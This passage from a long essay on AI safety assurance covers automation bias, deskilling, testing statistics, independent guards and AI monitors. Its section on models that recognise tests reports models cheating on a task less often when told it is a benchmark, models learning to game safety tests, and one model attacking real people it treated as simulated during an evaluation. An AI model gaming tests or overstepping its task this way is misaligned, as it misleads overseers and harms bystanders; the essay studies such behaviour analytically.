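Either Utah or Doctronic may end the agreement at any time and for any reason, but the state may find this hard once many patients rely on the software. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, describes repeat use as "off the charts". If 50,000 patients depended on the software when a fault appeared, shutting it down overnight would send them to clinics where a new patient may wait weeks or months. Some would run out of medicines they need. Officials might then keep a faulty system running because stopping it seemed worse, which is the situation Collingridge warned about.

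Utah is already expanding the programme. In October 2026 it approved three more health pilots in which software could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026).

The state could keep the option of withdrawing the software by expanding its use only as far as doctors could take over the work. Doctronic says it has more than 100 doctors in Utah. If 100 of them could each check 30 renewals a day, the state could cap the software at 3,000 a day. It could also occasionally require the company to switch to full human review to show that it still can. The cap would make the service more expensive, because the company would have to keep doctors available even though it seldom needed them.

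## Whether human overseers reduce the risk

Utah let software renew prescriptions partly because doctors would check its work, and many other plans for using AI in safety-critical settings also rely on human reviewers. A system may meet a regulator's limit only because a person reviews its output, and a developer required to prove safety may cite its reviewers as evidence. Some people would keep a human in charge for moral reasons even if that prevented no errors. But whether reviewers make anyone safer depends on what share of the system's errors they catch, and in experiments they often catch fewer than a hospital or regulator would hope.

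### The irony of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described why human oversight of automation is difficult in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a job because they think people do it badly, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Since the machine does the ordinary work, the operator gets little practice, yet she has to step in at the hardest moments. If the machine makes better decisions than she does, she has no good way to check them in real time.

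In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the same thing is now happening to people who supervise AI, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". The evidence is stronger for some causes than for others.

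### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers can measure it by deliberately giving people wrong answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists thought a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

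| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows roughly how often radiologists caught the software's mistakes. Even the best group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. A wrong rating is not always dangerous, and no hospital would buy software that erred on 12 of 40 scans. But radiologists would have more reason to trust software that was usually right, so they might catch even fewer of its mistakes.

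A hospital also needs to know whether its doctors would notice if good software started to fail. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this on 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers told them that the AI was 96% accurate, but set its accuracy to 90% for the first ten recordings, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the third ten and 0% for the last ten.

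The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten recordings to 58% in the last ten. Every answer from the AI was wrong in those last ten, so the physicians caught 58% of its errors, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. They also had an extra clue, because the picture of the heartbeat on the screen no longer matched the sound. After the experiment, only 12.5% mentioned that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes.

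The first ten recordings show a different problem. The AI alone would have made one mistake in ten, but the physicians made almost two, so they must have changed some of its right answers to wrong ones. Adding these spoiled answers to the uncaught errors gives

total error rate = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

where e is the machine's error rate, c is the catch rate, and f is the share of the machine's right answers that the overseer wrongly changes. If the machine errs once in 1,000 decisions and the overseer catches 90% of its errors, she still adds more errors than she removes if she spoils more than about 1 in 1,100 of its right answers. She may reduce the total harm anyway, because an unnecessary extra test usually does less damage than a missed tumour.

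### Why judging first did not help

In the heart-sound trial, half of the physicians gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues are among those who recommend this, because people who see a machine's answer first tend to anchor on it. It did not help in this trial, where the physicians who judged first scored 52% on the last ten recordings and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%.

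The physicians' first answers did not become less accurate during the trial, so some of them judged a heart correctly and then switched to agree with the faulty AI. Their confidence in their first answers had dropped by the third set of recordings, but their trust in the AI did not clearly drop until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led the physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

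The trial had only 24 people in each group, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm. In an earlier experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021), similar methods reduced people's reliance on wrong advice, though the task was choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Physicians in the trial were free to abandon a first answer that was right. A hospital could instead record each physician's first answer and send every disagreement with the AI to a second doctor.

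The trial was also artificial. Examining the patient might have helped the physicians, but they could not do so. They also had none of the interruptions and time pressure of a real clinic. Real software is likely to fail more gradually, which would be harder to notice.

### Long waits for a rare error

People are bad at spotting things they seldom see. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

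Improving an AI system prevents less harm if its overseer catches a smaller share of errors as they become rarer. For example, the system might go from one dangerous error in 100 decisions to one in 1,000, while the overseer's catch rate falls from 90% to 50% because she sees so few errors. The system would then make a tenth as many dangerous errors, but uncaught errors would fall only by half, from 10 to 5 in every 10,000 decisions.

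On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software kept changing how it classified her and did not predict that she would cross in front of the car. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but waited another second, because Uber had programmed a delay to prevent braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.

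That left the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to stop the car, but her phone had distracted her. She had the authority and the means to stop it, and the board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her less hard. But Uber had asked Vasquez to spend hours alone watching a car that seldom required her to intervene. Some months earlier, the company had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. A camera filmed the drivers, but managers rarely checked whether they were watching the road.

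Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares overseers like Vasquez to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. An overseer can absorb the blame for a failure that she had little power to prevent, which protects the company and the reputation of its technology. Vasquez fits this description only partly, since she could have looked up. But her lapse was a predictable result of the job Uber had given her, and punishing her did nothing to make the next safety driver more attentive. A company that expects the overseer to take the blame also has less reason to find out whether she can do the job.

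### Loss of skill

Two studies tested whether doctors who use AI during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, get worse at working without it. The AI marks possible growths on the screen. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews the first, by Budzyń and colleagues in Poland. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, report the second, from Norway.

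| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, of whom 6 were experienced |
| Examinations without AI | 1,443 | 3,274 |
| When the later ones took place | while the doctors were using AI for other patients | after the doctors had stopped using AI |
| What counted as a detection | at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) or a cancer | at least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
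| Detection rate before AI | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| Detection rate afterwards | 22.4% | 30.0% |

The Polish result attracted a lot of attention because these doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, yet within three months they found growths in about a fifth fewer patients. But the study was observational, and the researchers may not have fully corrected for differences between the patients before and after. Zhou also notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced growths per patient did not change.

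The Norwegian study found no significant loss of skill in either experienced or inexperienced doctors. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may be temporary and fade once doctors stop using the AI. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian figures are also consistent with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of a detection to a 12% rise. The larger losses in that range overlap with the Polish estimate, so the two results conflict less than they appear to.

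Loss of skill may do little harm while the AI is working. In a review of 44 trials, cited by Zhou, doctors found growths in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't. The loss matters if the AI breaks down, or if the hospital relies on the doctor to find what the AI misses. Neither study measured how many of the AI's mistakes the doctors caught, so a hospital can't estimate that rate from either one.

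### Errors that people and machines share

An alert, skilled overseer can still miss the same things as the machine. If software and a radiologist each miss 10% of tumours, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of tumours go undetected. But if half of the tumours that the software misses are also too faint for the radiologist to see, at least 5% go undetected.

In practice, human overseers probably miss some of the same cases as the model. American radiologists missed 19 of the 49 cancers in scans that a model would have cleared. They had not seen the model's result, so they could not have been deferring to it, and some of the tumours they missed were probably just hard to see.

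Software may also make mistakes that no person would, such as failing to recognise a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, and an attentive human can catch these easily. A radiologist's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how often she will catch the software's errors, because that depends on her accuracy on the particular cases the software gets wrong.

### Overseeing AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, such as changing a program or moving files, and often ask the user for permission along the way. The user has to supervise the agent while doing her own work. After many harmless requests, she may approve the next one without reading it closely. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue, and report that even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as trusting an agent to follow its written plan.

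Some agents act too fast for a person to check everything they do. If ten agents each take one action a second and a person needs ten seconds to check an action, she can check 1% of the actions. She could stop the agents when something looks wrong, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and attempts to undo the damage may fail when an agent has already done something irreversible.

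Mitchell and colleagues also describe how training could make the problem worse. Developers often use people's approval as a signal when they train or evaluate agents. Tired users tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so training may produce agents that write more of them, making mistakes harder for later users to notice. This is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk, not a measured effect. Evidence on agents is generally limited. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks, and researchers are only beginning to study what people do at work.

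### When people do catch errors

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One explanation is that someone who is good at a task can also tell when to ignore the AI's advice.

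In the heart-sound trial, once the AI had begun to fail, physicians outperformed it on their own but did worse with it than without it. They had been better off trusting it at the start, and nobody told them that this had changed. Overseers apparently need both to outperform the AI and to know that they do. A hospital can help by tracking the software's results across thousands of patients and warning doctors when those results get worse, since no single doctor sees enough cases to be sure.

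Overseers are also more useful when they have information that the machine lacks. Stanislav Petrov could doubt the Soviet satellite warning because ground radar showed no missiles. A doctor who can examine the patient can likewise check the software's output against other evidence, whereas a radiologist who looks at the same image as the software has only her own reading of it.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that software should show when its confidence is low, but Vaccaro and colleagues found no clear benefit from showing people the AI's confidence or explanations. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an explanation can make people trust a wrong answer more. Software can go further by declining to answer and passing the case to a person, as Utah's prescription software did with 28% of its requests, but this doesn't help with wrong answers it gives with high confidence.

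Finally, the overseer must be able to refuse. Doctors in Utah's pilot initially withheld approval from 9% of the renewals that the software recommended, so review by someone with real authority is not always a formality. To protect that authority, Mitchell and colleagues would choose overseers who do not benefit from approving the output and remove targets that reward speed. They also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. These measures work even when overseers do not realise that their judgement is slipping, but they cost money, which reduces the savings that made the AI attractive.

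### What the law asks of overseers

The AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
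- stop the system safely

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act goes further and requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. It allows exceptions for police and border control.

The physicians in the heart-sound trial had much of what Article 14 requires. They knew how accurate the AI was supposed to be, received an explanation of its displays, and could always overrule it. They still missed 42% of its errors in the last part of the trial. The article lists what overseers must be able to do, but it does not set a minimum catch rate or require anyone to measure one. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for putting the duty mainly on the companies that supply AI, when the system's design and the conditions of its use also cause the bias. For example, warning radiologists about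 automation bias does little if they have only 20 seconds per scan.

In September, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) reports the committee's conclusion that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement. The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach their own view. Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, adds that they need the time and the practical power to act on it. The trial suggests that reviewers must also hold to their view, because some physicians reached their own and then gave it up. The deadline for the government's reply has passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human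 Rights*.

British law also gives people rights when a machine alone makes a significant decision using their personal data, including the right to contest the decision and to have a human intervene. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, explains that these safeguards do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved. If an organisation can meet that test with a reviewer who rarely catches anything, the people affected lose these safeguards and get little protection from the review.

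### What a measured catch rate would change

An organisation can measure its catch rate by planting known errors among real cases and counting how many its reviewers find. Airport security does something similar with software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting errors to test people who oversee AI agents, and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, would require every executive who relies on human oversight to run such a test.

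The result could reverse a decision to deploy. For example, suppose the software misses 12 cancers in every 10,000 scans, but a screening programme will accept no more than 5. The programme plans to have radiologists check every scan.

| Catch rate | Missed cancers per 10,000 scans |
|---|---|
| 90%, a hopeful assumption | 1.2 |
| 58%, as in the last part of the heart-sound trial | 5.0 |
| 45.5%, as for very experienced radiologists given wrong suggestions | 6.5 |
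| 19.8%, as for inexperienced radiologists | 9.6 |

The experimental rates come from other tasks, so the programme should not simply adopt one. But the software passes easily on the optimistic assumption and fails at either of the last two rates, so the result depends heavily on a number that few organisations have.

The programme would also need to plant enough errors. If it plants 50 and the radiologists catch 33, the true catch rate could be between about 51% and 79%. At 51%, nearly 6 cancers per 10,000 would get through, so someone who wants proof of safety would reject the software. If the radiologists catch 132 out of 200, the bottom of the range rises to about 59%, and the software narrowly passes.

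If the programme planted errors only as often as real ones occur, it would need about 167,000 scans to plant 200. It could plant one in every 100 scans instead and finish after 20,000, but seeing more errors would make the radiologists more alert than usual. It could deal with this by continuing to plant errors at that rate for as long as it uses the software. It would also have to count how often the radiologists overrule the software when it is right, and repeat the measurement after a major update, since a new version may make mistakes that are harder to see.

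If radiologists catch few of the software's errors, the programme can give them more time per scan or let the software clear only the scans on which it rarely errs. If neither works, the programme should judge the software as though nobody were checking it. If the software still meets the limit, it can run alone.

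## How much can be known before deployment

A screening programme can count the cancers its software misses, but the rarer a failure is, the more tests it takes to show how often it happens. Showing that a system meets the strictest safety limits would take more tests than anyone could run.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system passes n tests in a row, and its true chance of failing each test is p. If the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find the highest p that still fits the result reasonably well, a tester sets this chance at 5%:

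(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under the statistical rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can say with 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 times. If it failed more often than that, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than one in 20. The true rate might be much lower, or even zero, but the tests do not show that.

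| Claim | Clean run needed | What that would take |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 missed cancers per 10,000 cleared scans | 6,000 scans | a few months at a busy centre, plus time to learn who had cancer |
| Fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph for about 12.5 years |
| Less than one failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours | one copy running for 342,000 years, or 1,000 copies for 342 years |

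Aviation regulators limit catastrophic failures to one per billion hours. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock used the American road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to work out how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives their result as 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot show that a car is safe before it goes on sale.

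Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are almost enough, but only if nobody died in a crash involving one of its cars. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and three would raise it to about 711 million. Waymo also drove most of those miles as a taxi service, so nobody had this evidence when the service began.

Measuring the death rate takes much longer than setting an upper limit on it. An estimate accurate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for 100 test cars. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers, one contributor pointed out that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year would need only 14 years. However, putting that many cars on the road would already be deployment.

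### Why cleverer testing does not close the gap

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examined the ways engineers hoped to avoid such long tests. It gave the example of a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even running 10,000 copies at once, engineers would wait an average of 114 years to see a single failure.

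Engineers can extrapolate from debugging by fixing each bug as it appears, plotting the falling failure rate and extending the line. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on only 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years, because the bugs remaining by then almost never cause a failure.

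*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows the same diminishing returns in test data from a military-style command and control system. Nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold.

Another hope was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make similar mistakes, and Butler and Finelli pointed out that nobody can test for independence at failure rates this low either. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours, engineers could test for 100 years, see no joint failure and conclude that the versions were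 independent. They would then underestimate the risk of joint failure by a factor of more than 300.

Butler and Finelli saw two unappealing options. Engineers could relax the reliability requirement to a level that tests can demonstrate, or give up measuring reliability by experiment. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate extreme reliability through statistical testing, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

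However, by Butler and Finelli's formula, engineers could test a system to the same standard in about 16 days if it received only one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second. Ashmore (2014) argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Software that reads scans has some of this advantage, because a computer can run it on ten years of old images in days. Finding out the right answers takes longer, because someone must follow each woman for a year or more to learn whether she had cancer.

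### What earlier evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini asked what a clean test should lead someone to expect if they knew nothing else about a program. With their way of representing ignorance, the chance that a program will run for another t hours after t<sub>0</sub> hours without failure is

t<sub>0</sub> ÷ (t<sub>0</sub> + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and a 9% chance of running another 10,000. To have a 50% chance of running another billion hours without a failure, it must already have run for a billion without one.

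Engineers usually know more than this, because they have designed, reviewed and analysed the program. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how to combine that knowledge with tests through conservative Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference means starting with a degree of belief and revising it as evidence arrives. The engineers might start out 95% sure that the program contains no dangerous fault.

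If the program contains a fault, nobody knows how often it causes a failure, so the method conservatively assumes the failure rate that makes the forecast worst. A fault that caused frequent failures would have shown up in the test, and an extremely rare one would do little harm later, so the worst rate lies in between. For a test of 1,000 hours and a forecast of 10,000, the worst rate is about one failure in 4,000 hours. A program with that fault would have a 78% chance of passing the test, but a 7% chance of both passing the test and running the next 10,000 hours without failure.

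To find the risk, the engineers divide the chance of a program that passes the test and fails later by the chance of any program that passes:

0.05 × (0.78 − 0.07) ÷ (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.78) ≈ 3.6%

The program therefore has at least a 96% chance of running without failure for the next 10,000 hours. Someone who started from ignorance would put that chance at 9%. This is why Bloomfield and Rushby think that n hours without failure can support confidence in about 10n more. On their approach, a test of 10,000 hours might justify the first 100,000 hours of service, and that experience would in turn justify a longer period with more copies in use.

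Most of this confidence comes from what the engineers believed before the test. They already gave the program at least a 95% chance of never failing dangerously, and 1,000 clean hours raised their confidence in the next 10,000 hours by only about one percentage point. If they had started 50% sure, the same test would have brought them to only about 60%.

Littlewood and Strigini doubted that engineers could often justify such strong beliefs. Suppose a company has used the same method on n programs, all of them turned out reliable enough, and it has no other evidence. The chance that the next program will also be reliable enough is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). The company needs 18 successes out of 18 to reach 95%, and it can't count a program as a success until that program has run for a very long time.

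For conventional aircraft software, the belief at least rests on a detailed understanding of how the program works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning, in which developers adjust millions or billions of numbers until a network performs well. They therefore think AI may not qualify for conservative Bayesian inference. For a network that reads mammograms, nobody could start out 95% sure that it makes no dangerous errors, because everyone already knows that it makes some.

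### When the safety argument is wrong

A calculated risk is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which considers extremely unlikely disasters such as a particle collider destroying the Earth. They split the risk into two parts:

P(failure) = P(failure | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(failure | argument unsound) × P(unsound)

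The vertical bar means "if". Suppose a company calculates that its system will fail once in a billion hours. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument contains a serious mistake, and in that case the system fails once in 100,000 hours. The expected rate is

(1 in a billion × 0.999) + (1 in 100,000 × 0.001) ≈ 11 in a billion

The expected failure rate is 11 times what the company calculated, almost entirely because the argument might contain a mistake. If engineers improved the design until the calculated rate was one failure in a trillion hours, the expected rate would fall only to about 10 failures in a billion hours. The company would do better to pay outsiders to look for errors in the argument. If this reduced the chance of a serious mistake to 1 in 10,000, the expected rate would fall to about 2 failures in a billion hours.

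The formula shows why nobody should take "one in a billion" literally without asking how often arguments of that kind turn out to be wrong. It does not give a regulator a precise risk, because both of the added numbers are guesses.

Littlewood and Strigini describe a harsher version, in which engineers assume that the system will fail whenever one of their other assumptions is false. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an assumption is false, the engineers cannot claim a risk of failure below 1 in 1,000. This approach is too pessimistic for a machine that becomes only slightly less reliable outside its normal conditions, but it is more reasonable for a neural network, because nobody can predict what a network will do with images unlike those it was trained on.

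### Why the assumptions are weaker for AI

The rule of three assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the cases the system will handle in use, but conditions can change after testing. Suppose software misses a cancer in 1 of every 1,000 scans from the scanners on which a hospital tested it, but in 1 of every 50 from a newer type of scanner. If the newer scanners come to supply a tenth of the images, the overall miss rate will nearly triple. Littlewood and Strigini noted that nobody could calculate a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another, and the same program could be much less reliable at one site than at the next.

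Updates can also make earlier results a poor guide. American telephone switches reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes of downtime a year until 15 January 1990. That day, a fault in a recent software update disrupted AT&T's long-distance network for about nine hours, or 180 times the yearly limit.

The National Academies committee expects rules on retesting and recertification to expand to cover updates to machine-learning models. Frequent updates would leave very little evidence about how safe each version is. If a fleet drove 10 million miles a month without a death and received new software every month, the data would show only that each version caused fewer than 30 deaths per 100 million miles, an upper limit about 27 times the human rate.

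The inputs to many AI systems are also open-ended. Suppose there are 100,000 kinds of strange traffic situation, and a car meets each kind once in 100 million miles on average, so it meets one of them about every 1,000 miles. After 10 million miles of testing, it will have met only about a tenth of them. Even if the engineers fix every problem they find, the car will meet an unfamiliar situation about every 1,100 miles.

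Bloomfield and Rushby think that difficult cases in real driving do not become rarer as developers collect more of them. In San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged her several yards. Such an accident was unlikely to be in the training data. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the developer of a general-purpose model typically doesn't know where customers will use it, so the developer can't list the hazards there.

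Random tests also reveal little about deliberate attacks. Researchers have made small stickers that cause image-recognition software to misread traffic signs, and a tester could photograph signs at random for centuries without coming across the right pattern.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model, unlike a bridge, might behave differently when it is being tested. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 of every 100 real tasks, but recognises 98% of tests and does nothing harmful in those. Its failure rate in tests will be 1 in 5,000, so it will probably pass 3,000 tests in a row. The tester will then put its failure rate below 1 in 1,000, when the true rate is at least ten times higher. More tests of the same kind would move the estimate towards 1 in 5,000, even further from the true rate.

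Some evidence suggests that this has begun to happen. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative, using a task that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 could complete by cheating. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The experiment used one artificial task, so it does not show how much better Fable 5.2 behaves in tests generally.

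*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models also went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American models.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, compared how AI agents responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real work. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for shifted its results substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

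A model can do real damage because it treats a real situation as a test. In July 2026, during a British government evaluation of hacking ability, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. In its written reasoning, the model often treated its targets as simulated without good grounds. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to count such behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

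Since the error can go in either direction, a developer can't correct for it by adding a fixed safety margin. The developer has to compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. It can make that comparison only after some deployment, perhaps a small one inside the company.

### Narrowing the conditions of use

If nobody can test a system for every situation, an operator can limit the situations it encounters. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running a driverless shuttle bus on a dedicated track instead of a shared road, so that it does not need sophisticated AI to detect what is around it.

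Narrow operating conditions help most when people can collect thousands of examples and check the answers. If a hospital checks 30,000 cases and finds no dangerous errors, it can claim a dangerous error rate below 1 in 10,000. With 300,000 cases, it can claim a rate below 1 in 100,000. Most claims about medical software fall in this range. These claims hold only while the system stays within the tested conditions, so the hospital also needs a way to detect changes such as a new scanner or an unusual group of patients.

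### Proving small components correct

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, which no set of tests can do. Engineers might prove, for example, that a robot's control program never commands its arm to exceed a certain speed. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought proof could not yet give practically complete assurance for any real application. Engineers have since proved much larger programs correct, including the core of an operating system, and computers can check every step of the proof.

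Littlewood and Strigini's deeper objection still applies, because a proof is about a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may leave out something important, such as a worn brake. A proof can therefore make us nearly certain of what the program will do, but less certain of what the robot will do.

Formal proof helps little with perception, because nobody can write a complete formal description of what a pedestrian looks like. Researchers can prove that slight changes to an image will not alter a network's answer, but in 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby found that these methods worked only on fairly simple systems. A network could also pass such a check while giving the same wrong answer every time.

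### Adding an independent guard

Engineers can also give an AI system a simple safeguard, like a reactor's protection system. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an AI-controlled drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain airspace. A conventional navigation system can check the drone's position and take over if it crosses the boundary.

Suppose 100 such drones fly for about four months, a total of 300,000 hours, and the AI never tries to leave the permitted area. By the rule of three, it tries less than once in 100,000 hours. Engineers then trigger the guard 30,000 times without a failure, which puts its failure rate below 1 in 10,000. If the two kinds of failure are independent, a drone will escape less than once in a billion hours. The engineers have supported this claim in months instead of 342,000 years. They have also stayed within a limit that Littlewood and Strigini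 report from British nuclear guidance, under which no one could assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands.

The calculation depends on the AI and the guard failing independently. This is plausible for a drone, because the guard does not use the AI to locate the drone, but much less plausible for a car. A guard that checks the car's planned movements against the AI's own picture of the road cannot protect a pedestrian who is missing from that picture. A simple emergency brake with its own sensor can protect that pedestrian, but Bloomfield and Rushby note that collisions ahead are only one of many hazards. They cite a study that sorted 5.9 million crashes involving human drivers into 37 categories. If a more capable guard also uses AI, both systems may fail on the same difficult scenes.

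No simple device can tell whether an AI agent is writing harmful code, so developers often use a second AI model to monitor it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the second model reviews the agent's actions and the reasoning the agent writes down as it works. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the institute's tests that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

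A developer can't assume that a monitor will work as well on its next model as on its last. A monitor that catches 99% of planted sabotage attempts reduces the risk about a hundredfold, but only if real attempts are no harder to spot than planted ones. That reduction is valuable, but if the risk without the monitor is unknown, the developer can't conclude that the remaining risk is as low as one in a billion.

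### Learning from use

Real use solves the problem of unrealistic tests and can supply far more cases than any trial. If 1,000 hospitals each let the same software clear 10,000 scans a year, and a particular kind of fault never appeared in that year's ten million cases, its rate would be below about 1 in 3 million. This holds only if the software stayed the same and someone would have noticed the fault. The second condition is a large assumption when no radiologist looks at the scans.

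Data from use can justify every stage of a deployment except the first. Before that stage, the hospitals have to rely on trials with past scans and silent trials alongside their radiologists, which can support claims of a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000. That may well be good enough for a screening programme, but the operator of a nuclear reactor would need a safeguard that does not depend on the AI.

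## Why the acceptable level differs between settings

A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be good enough for software that clears mammograms. Airlines make about 40 million flights a year, and at that rate 4,000 of them would crash. Seven features of a setting explain most of the difference in what people can reasonably accept:

- how bad a failure is, and how many people it can harm
- whether anyone can undo the harm
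- how much time people have to step in
- whether the system has a safe state to fall back to, as a car does when it can stop
- how well people do the job now
- who benefits and who bears the risk
- how soon an error comes to light

### Breast screening in Sweden

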